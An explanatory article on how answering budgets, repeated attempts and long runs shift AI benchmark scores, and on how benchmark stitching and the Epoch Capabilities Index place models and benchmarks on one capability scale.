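Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right. A model with a 5% chance per attempt solves a question within 10 attempts 40% of the time and within 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. In practice, the measure is useful only where something can pick out the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

The average over a whole benchmark behaves differently. In an invented example, a model scores 10% on each of two benchmarks with one attempt per question. On the first, its chance p of answering correctly in one attempt is 10% for every question. On the second, p is 37% for a quarter of the questions, 2.7% for another quarter, 0.27% for a third quarter and 0.03% for the rest.

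| Attempts per question | Equal difficulty | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 31% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |

On the mixed benchmark, a few attempts solve the easy questions, and further attempts help only with the hard ones. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group of questions, raising the score by 21 to 25 points. Putting the average p of 10% into the formula would predict a score of 65% for ten attempts, more than twice the true figure. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that using the average p can never underestimate the average score, because the formula gives diminishing returns as p rises.

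Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied a regularity that other researchers had found on mathematics problems:

−ln(average success) ≈ a/kᵇ

They found that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with k, as the formula for one problem implies. The average failure rate follows a power law only if the benchmark has enough very hard problems, specifically if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts. A single problem with p = 50% has a failure rate of 0.1% after ten attempts.

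The hardest problems determine the curve at large k, but a small sample gives the least information about them. With p = 0.1%, 100 attempts have a 90% chance of all failing, which looks the same as p = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution to the success rates, including the share of problems with no successes, and calculated the curve from it. On artificial data, this method's error in estimating b was about a tenth of that from a straight-line fit to the averages.

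Roberts and colleagues asked how a developer should train a model that will get many attempts. They added a term for the number of attempts, k, to Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula. They also fixed the answering budget at 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, so smaller models get more attempts. In one test, all the models had the same training compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same answering budget. A model with 37 million parameters got 27 attempts and scored 49.9% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best model with a conventional ratio of tokens to parameters had 455 million parameters, got two attempts, and scored 27.3%. None of the models in the study had more than a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different for leading models.

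### How far scores move with the answering budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured the effect on much stronger models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks. Published evaluations typically allow about 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and a million for FrontierMath. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and they summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. After each submission, they were told only that the answer had been saved in one version of the experiment, and whether it was right in the other.

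Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, and that a budget of up to 5 million raised it by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

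Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Testing with this feedback is generous because a model can keep guessing until it is told an answer is right, and someone asking a hard question usually can't tell it that. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions improved scores on all five benchmarks, though their FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

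In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. One likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens, so the longest tasks are the first to exceed a fixed budget. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

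Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models complete longer cybersecurity tasks. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the apparent gap between generations depends on the budget, and the trend over time was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

Spending on compute can rise because models take on bigger tasks or because they use more compute for the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two cases. Suppose an older model spends $1 on a task that would cost $50 in human labour, and a newer one spends $40 on a task that would cost $2,000. Spending has risen fortyfold, but in both cases it is 2% of the human cost. If the newer model spent $40 on the original task, the share would be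 80%, leaving little room to improve scores further by spending more.

### Day-long runs

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores rise when models work on one problem for many hours. The benchmark, from ByteDance, has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, formal mathematics and games. A human expert needs an average of 57 hours per task. Models can test their work and submit it repeatedly for scoring against hidden criteria. The researchers ran five models on each task three times, for 12 hours per run, and extended some runs to 28 or 72 hours. The experiments totaled about 38,000 hours.

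They fitted the average of each model's best score so far to a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, which they call a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of it, and β sets the steepness. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five, a curve with S_max = 55.4, t_mid = 0.79 hours and β = 0.93 comes close to the published scores:

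| Hours | Published score | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

The same curve gives 53.2 after 24 hours, so doubling the time would add only about two points.

The curve fits closely, with R² (the share of variation that it explains) at 0.997 or higher for all five models. Such high values are partly expected, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the noise. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. A straight line in the logarithm of time did clearly worse, at 0.72. The results are good evidence that progress levels off, but they hardly favour this formula over the other S-shaped curves. Fits to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs to within a point,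 though the models gained only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. The 72-hour runs also followed the curve, but they covered only 18 tasks and two models.

Zhu and colleagues explain the shape with a simple model of progress. If x is the share of the attainable score that a model has reached, then

dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the model has little finished work to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be done. This explanation assumes that tasks have similar midpoints and that finished parts help about equally with unfinished ones. Progress on a single task often looks nothing like the curve. When GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves, only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, and most of the gain came in a few jumps.

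Long runs also differ from repeated sampling because the model can use what it learned from earlier attempts in later ones. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ assumes independent attempts, so it would not account for this gain.

The horizontal axis in EdgeBench is elapsed time, an imperfect measure of compute because a faster server produces more tokens in an hour and GPT-5.4's service became less reliable during the experiment. The amount of text a model can keep in view also affects its score. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's limit from 200,000 tokens to a million added 4.4 points after 12 hours on a subset of tasks.

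### What a compute-to-score law must now specify

A forecast that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will score 70% is incomplete unless it gives the conditions of the test. To make a scaling law usable, researchers have to separate pretraining compute from reinforcement learning compute and state whether they count the compute of any teacher model. They also have to fix the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, the feedback between attempts, and the tools available, since a model that can run Python, for instance, doesn't need to be good at long multiplication.

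Researchers can rarely fit such a law to published results. Evaluators state answering limits in tokens, turns or hours, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent token budgets for two of their five main benchmarks. They recommend reporting the whole curve of score against answering compute, and comparing generations of models at the same budget.

Training figures are even harder to recover. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained its o1 models. They cite an increase of more than tenfold in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to its successor o3, but we can't calculate the amount from the ratio alone. A tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 10% of o1's pretraining compute if it started at 1%, but to three times that compute if it started at 30%.

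DeepSeek discloses more. It used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the GPU-hours spent on the model's pretraining. This figure gives only a rough number of operations, because generating answers uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. The 5–20% range gives 1.8 × 10²² to 7.1 × 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero.

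Leaving out compute spent after pretraining or while answering can make training methods seem to improve faster than they do. Suppose two models have the same pretraining compute, and the newer one scores 70% instead of 50% only because it writes answers a hundred times as long. In a law fitted only to pretraining compute and release date, all 20 points would count as algorithmic progress.

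## How benchmark stitching works

Benchmark stitching uses published test scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. It makes two models comparable even if they never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link their tests. The calculation uses only the scores, not training compute or release dates, so undisclosed or incomplete compute figures do not affect the estimates. Researchers can also compare the results with compute or time afterwards without circular reasoning.

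Ho and colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the method in November 2025. Epoch AI uses it to maintain an index of leading models.

### The equation

The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b with a logistic curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point.

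Ho and colleagues wanted the simplest workable curve. They assumed that a score rises in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, then smoothed the corners to get a logistic curve. The version with sharp corners fitted almost equally well. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and both had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model, which they accept is a simplification.

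The slope depends on how varied the questions are. Suppose every question follows a logistic curve with a slope of 2, and half have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1. A model with a capability of 1 gets 98% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half, for a total of 74%. If all the questions had a difficulty of 0, the same model would score 88%. The mixed benchmark behaves roughly like a single test with a slope of 1. It separates similar models less sharply, but it is useful over a wider range of capability.

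### Linking two tests through a shared model

A small invented case shows how the linking works. Both tests have a slope of 2, and only model B has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not taken | 50% |

Solving the equation for the gap between model and benchmark gives

C_m − D_b = ln(s/(1 − s))/α_b

where s is the score. With a slope of 2, a score of 88% puts a model 1 unit above the benchmark, 50% puts it level, and 12% puts it 1 unit below.

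Setting the easy test's difficulty at 0 gives the scale a starting point. Model A is level with that test, so A's capability is also 0. Model B is 1 unit above the easy test, so its capability is 1. B is also 1 unit below the hard test, which puts the hard test's difficulty at 2. Model C is level with the hard test, so its capability is 2. The equation then predicts the missing scores. C should get about 98% on the easy test and A about 2% on the hard one, which anyone who can run the models can check.

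The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. Suppose B had scored 27% on the hard test instead of 12%, perhaps because its developer had trained it on similar questions. The hard test's estimated difficulty would then be 1.5, and C's estimated capability would drop from 2 to 1.5 even though C's score had not changed. When many models take both tests, one unusual result affects the estimates much less.

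Without B, the two remaining scores show only that A is level with the easy test and C with the hard one. C could be 2 units above A, 10 units above it or below it, and both scores would still fit perfectly. There would also be no basis for calling one test easy and the other hard, because only B's results show which is harder.

### Why slopes need more models

The example took the slopes as known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them too. B's 12% on the hard test is consistent with many combinations of slope and difficulty:

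| Slope of the hard test | Its difficulty | Capability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Model C's only score doesn't determine the hard test's slope, because a score of 50% means that the model's capability equals the test's difficulty whatever the slope. The slope can be found by adding a fourth model that has taken both tests. Suppose it scores 95% on the easy test, which puts its capability at about 1.5, and 27% on the hard one. From model B to the fourth model, capability rises by 0.5 and the log-odds on the hard test rise by 1, from −2 to −1. The hard test's slope is therefore 2, and its difficulty is 2, as before.

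One extra model is enough only if its scores are exact. If the fourth model had scored 93% on the easy test, its estimated capability would be about 1.3, and the hard test would have a slope of about 3.4 and a difficulty of about 1.6. That two-point change in one score would lower the estimate of C's capability by about 0.4. Estimating a slope well takes several models that differ clearly in capability and whose scores are not close to the floor or the ceiling.

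### Fixing the scale

No amount of data can determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. In the example, the capabilities are 0, 1 and 2, the difficulties are 0 and 2, and the slopes are 2. If we multiply every capability and difficulty by 5 and then add 10, and divide the slopes by 5, the capabilities become 10, 15 and 20, the difficulties 10 and 20, and the slopes 0.4. B's predicted score on the easy test is then σ(0.4 × 5), which is still 88%, and all the other predictions stay the same.

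Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because different sets of values predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues solve it by giving WinoGrande, the common-sense test, a slope of 1, which sets the scale's unit, and a difficulty of 0, which sets its zero point. When they anchored the scale to other benchmarks instead, the estimates usually changed very little.

### Fitting real scores

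Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use the same set-up for every model. The rest came from outside sources, where set-ups vary more. About 81% of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Observational methods that start with principal component analysis need scores for almost every pair, but stitching needs only enough overlap to connect the benchmarks.

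They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A model with only one score adds one unknown, its capability, and one score to estimate it from, so it doesn't help link the benchmarks. When they relaxed this filter, the overall results were similar, but more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates. They also left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many specialised programs for SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test. These systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks, so their capability estimates could be misleading.

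With 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two values that fix the scale, the model has 253 unknowns. That leaves about five scores for each unknown. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the following total as small as possible:

total = sum of (predicted score − actual score)² + (0.1/K) × (sum of all C_m², D_b² and α_b²)

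*Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI's documentation for its subject-specific scores, gives the formula, in which K is the number of unknowns. The first part is ordinary least squares, and the second is regularization, a small penalty on large values. With 253 unknowns, a capability of 1 adds about 0.0004 to the total, as much as an error of two percentage points in predicting a single score. The calculation takes a few seconds.

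The penalty matters most where the data barely constrain the fit. If every model scored 0% on a benchmark, least squares alone would raise that benchmark's difficulty without limit, because each increase would improve the fit. The penalty prevents this. It can also hide a missing link between models. With model B removed from the small example, the penalty is lowest when A, C and both tests are all at 0, so the program would report that A and C are equally capable, although the scores provide no evidence that they are.

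These are some of the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated:

| Model | Capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 |
| o1-mini (high reasoning effort) | 2.16 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 |

A value such as 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gaps between models with a familiar one. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini is about half that far above GPT-4. The order of the models broadly matches what users would expect. The capabilities of new models also rise steadily over time, even though the calculation does not use release dates.

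### Why the hardest benchmarks look too hard

The fit gave the hardest benchmarks difficulties well above the capabilities of the best models of November 2025. Ho and colleagues think these difficulties are probably too high, because few models had done well on the newest tests and most scores were on the flat bottom of the curve.

Errors there tend to inflate the estimate. Suppose a new test has 100 questions, and the two best models have capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5. The table shows the slope and difficulty that their results imply, with the middle row as the true performance and one question of luck in each direction:

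| Correct answers, model at 2.0 | Correct answers, model at 2.5 | Implied slope | Implied difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

A benchmark's difficulty is the point where its curve reaches 50%, and a shallow curve has to extend a long way to rise there from 5%. Chance variation that makes the curve look steeper lowers the estimated difficulty by 0.6, while the same amount of variation that makes it look shallower raises the estimate by 1.6. Lucky guesses by weak models also raise the estimate, because they lift the bottom of the curve and make it look flatter.

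A stronger model that scores 40% or 60% gives a far better estimate of a benchmark's difficulty. Until one appears, placing the benchmark three units beyond the best model is mostly extrapolation. Estimates of the models' capabilities are less affected, because they also depend on scores from easier tests.

### Exams, chess and single questions

Stitching is an adaptation of item response theory, the statistics of educational testing. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams of varying difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is σ(θ − z), where θ is the person's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A common extension gives each question a slope d:

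probability of a correct answer = σ(d(θ − z))

This is the stitching equation with a question in place of a benchmark. Exam boards often link two exams by using some of the same questions in both. AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but many models are tested on several benchmarks, so the benchmarks can be linked through those models.

Ho and colleagues use a benchmark's overall score because many developers publish nothing more detailed. This lets them include far more benchmarks than earlier applications of item response theory to language models, but least squares then counts every score equally, whether it comes from MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions or from a test with fifty. Splitting MMLU into two benchmarks would double its weight without adding any information. Fitting individual questions would avoid this problem.

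Stitching also resembles the Elo rating system, which chess players use to compare their strength. Here too, the expected result is a logistic function of a difference, the one between the two players' ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. Epoch AI compares benchmarks to chess puzzles, which can have Elo ratings based on which players solve them. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rate AI models in a similar way, but they don't measure how hard a test is, and they need a constant supply of new votes from users, whereas stitching reuses existing scores.

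### Joining item response theory to compute

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, work with individual questions and add compute to the calculation. They found that a model's ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

θ = a + b · log F

The predicted benchmark score is then the average of σ(d(θ − z)) over all the questions, each with its own difficulty z and slope d. Ability θ replaces the loss used in two-step prediction. The constants a and b are specific to the language model, while each question's z and d are the same for all models.

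In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has three questions with difficulties of 0, 1 and 3, all with a slope of 2. A developer's models have an ability of 1 at 10²² FLOP, and their ability rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Ability | Easiest question | Middle question | Hardest question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | 88% | 50% | 2% | 47% |
| 10²³ | 2 | 98% | 88% | 12% | 66% |
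| 10²⁴ | 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 50% | 83% |

The average keeps climbing because the score on the hardest question is still improving when the scores on the easier ones reach their ceiling. A forecaster who knows the difficulty of each question can predict this instead of guessing the shape of the curve from the averages.

Treating every combination of model and question separately would also require a million estimates for 100 models and 10,000 questions, instead of 100 abilities and 10,000 difficulties.

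Truong and colleagues use the probability that the model gave to the correct option or, for repeated attempts, the share that succeeded, instead of recording only whether an answer is right or wrong. In simulations with 100 questions, this let them estimate the question values from as few as two test takers. The right-or-wrong version needed 30 to 60 times as many.

They estimated the question values from existing models' answers, using 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. A new model then needs to answer only a small selection of questions. A program picks the most informative question given the answers so far, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and picks the next. When the questions have equal slopes, the best choice is one the model has about a 50% chance of getting right. Fifty questions per benchmark gave more reliable scaling estimates than the traditional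 approach. The estimated ability also predicted scores on other benchmarks, as long as they measured the same thing.

The method needs question-level results, which many leading developers do not publish, and known compute to fit the line. Ho and colleagues' version needs neither, so it is easier to apply to the best commercial models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's continuously updated stitched scale. It uses the same equation but more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

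ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The capabilities that Ho and colleagues published, 1.81 and 2.65, make one unit on their scale equal to about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to an ECI of 125, close to the 125.7 that Epoch AI listed in an early version of the index.

Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the index also uses seven newly added benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for varied, widely used, unsaturated tests of economically valuable skills. It also includes older benchmarks, often with scores from the developers, to extend the scale downwards. It leaves out leaderboards with Elo-style ratings because the equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

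The early version of the index contains a real chain like the one from A to C. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition, is harder than GSM8K and much easier than FrontierMath.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126.1 | 91% | 7% | – |
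| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini connect GSM8K to the competition problems, but both score near the top of GSM8K and near the bottom of the competition problems, where scores give the least precise estimates. If these were the only data, the 52-point gap between Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 would be very uncertain. Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty reduce that uncertainty.

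A model can also have several entries, one for each amount of reasoning. In the same listing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without extended reasoning and 139.2 with a budget of 64,000 tokens. An ECI score therefore describes a model under particular test conditions, even though the equation contains no term for them.

Epoch AI refits all the values together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. This happens when new results change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark used to test the model.

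### Reading a gap as expected scores

Epoch AI stresses that only the differences between models' ECI values are meaningful. The scale has no maximum. In principle, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because the equation converts any 10-point gain into the same change in log-odds on a given benchmark.

What the gain does to a score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. The last two rows apply the same equation to the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2:

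| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

An increase in ECI from 145 to 150 corresponds to a gain of 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. From 169 to 174, the gain is about 4 percentage points on WeirdML and half a point on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark takes 2.77/α_b ECI points, where α_b is the benchmark's slope. That is about 35 ECI points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. Because ARC-AGI is steeper, it separates models near its level better but saturates sooner.

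These are averages, and individual models can be far from them. In the early listing, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained by distillation all had an ECI of about 136, but they scored 38%, 22% and 51% on OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch AI notes that the uncertainty band around its curves is for the expected score, so an individual model's score can easily be outside it.

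The estimated distances between models are also less reliable than their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate stitched scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast quality-adjusted AI prices fall, and found a decline of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu then removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, where models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions, but the spacing changed enough to shift the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year.

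### Scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. For each subject, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates model capabilities using only that subject's benchmarks. A model needs useful scores on at least two of those benchmarks to receive a subject score.

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15. A model with a general ECI of 155 should score 68% on it. If the model scores 82% instead, that suggests an ECI of about 160. Epoch AI explains that a Math ECI of 160 means the model does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

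Subject scores can reveal a sudden jump, or a family of models that has become unusually good at one subject. They cannot show whether mathematics is improving faster than programming over the long run, because Epoch AI scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI builds the Cyber ECI by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fitting them together with the general ones. It then estimates each model's capability from the cybersecurity results. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but too few other results for a general ECI.

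### The change to a Bayesian model

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and how likely each value is. Ho and colleagues had drawn error bars by moving one capability until the fit became 5% worse. Those bars show how sensitive the fit is to that capability, but not how likely they are to contain its true value. The new index reports the average of an AI model's plausible capability values and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true capability if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold.

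The Bayesian model starts with very loose assumptions about capability and difficulty. It estimates how much slopes usually vary from all the benchmarks together, so a benchmark with only a few low scores gets a slope closer to the typical one. This should reduce some of the extreme difficulty estimates. During the fit, the scale is fixed by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to 1, instead of by WinoGrande. Epoch AI then converts the results to a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because these two values are set in advance, they have no error bars, and the interval for any other model shows how uncertain its distance from the two fixed points is.

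The new version also handles noise differently. Each benchmark has its own noise level σ_b, and the expected spread of scores around a predicted score μ is

standard deviation = 2σ_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

If σ_b is 10 points, the spread is 10 points at a predicted score of 50% but less than 3 points at 98%. A three-point error therefore counts for much more at 98% than at 50% in the Bayesian model, while least squares weights the two equally. To be included, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but once it qualifies, its scores outside that range are also used.

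The update allows direct comparisons between models. The fit produces thousands of complete sets of plausible values, and the probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of sets in which its capability value is higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, these probabilities correspond to leads of about 0.6 and 2.3 standard deviations, so the lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be due to which scores happened to be available.

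The new method changed the scores very little. Models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one ECI point on average. On the updated scale, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169.

The new model's score distribution cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that this choice affects the results. Changing a perfect score to 99.9% instead of 99% raises its log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. Taken alone, that score would then imply an ECI 11 points higher on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and 29 points higher on one with a slope of 0.08. An AI model's other scores reduce the effect, but it is likely to be largest for the strongest models, because they have the most scores of 100%.

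## What a single capability number can and cannot measure

Putting every model on one scale assumes that models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at the others. This is largely true of today's language models, so a capability score predicts benchmark results fairly well. The score is less reliable for judging how much better one model is than another, because the gap between two scores depends on which tests are chosen and on the assumed shape of the curve relating capability to results on each test.

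### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those given by their fitted equation. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation explained an average of 71% of the variation between models (R² = 0.71), and on those with more than 40, it explained 81%. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 points, and an R² of 0.81 to about 9.

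Both figures are lower than the 86% that the equation explains across all the scores. Part of that 86% reflects differences between benchmarks rather than between models, because nearly every model does better on an easy benchmark than on a hard one. The figures for single benchmarks also slightly overstate how well the equation predicts scores, because each score was used to estimate the capability that then predicts it.

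The scatter around the curve limits how much one result can reveal about a model. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats it as the noise of a measuring instrument and works backwards from a score to an ECI:

error in ECI ≈ (error in score) / (α_b · s(1 − s))

Suppose actual scores scatter by 10 percentage points around the prediction. A score of 50% then gives a model's ECI to within about 2 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only to within 5 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Sixteen results as noisy as WeirdML's would narrow the error to about 1.3 points if their errors were independent, but they are not fully independent, because a model that beats its prediction on one programming test often beats it on another.

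### Strengths that one number averages out

Ho and colleagues found this kind of pattern on two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, the programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic works harder on code and Google DeepMind on images.

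In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham took scores from benchmarks released in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, estimated each missing score using the five most similar models, and ran a principal component analysis. The largest component accounted for about half the variation and gave most benchmarks similar positive weights, so it resembled a general capability score.

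The next component gave positive weights to simulated office work, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham compared its size with components from random tables of the same shape and found it only borderline significant. Filling gaps in the table from similar models may also have hidden some real differences.

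Later results support the pattern. In May 2026 Alexander Barry of Epoch AI reported that most generations of Claude had done better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI scores suggested. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores in mathematics. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software, so a programmer who chose between them by general score would have picked the one that did worse on software benchmarks.

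Burnham describes two possible reasons why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately, and the skills rise together because customers want all of them. Both worlds produce similar tables of scores, but in a contingent world, a model with a high capability score could still be poor at a new kind of task that its developer never worked on.

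Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's effort on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' large spending on specialised training data supports the same view, although such training might also help with other tasks. A benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

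Researchers also disagree about how many abilities the scores reveal. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single general factor. Such an analysis can detect only differences that appear in the tests and models it uses. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and testing AI models may require a different set.

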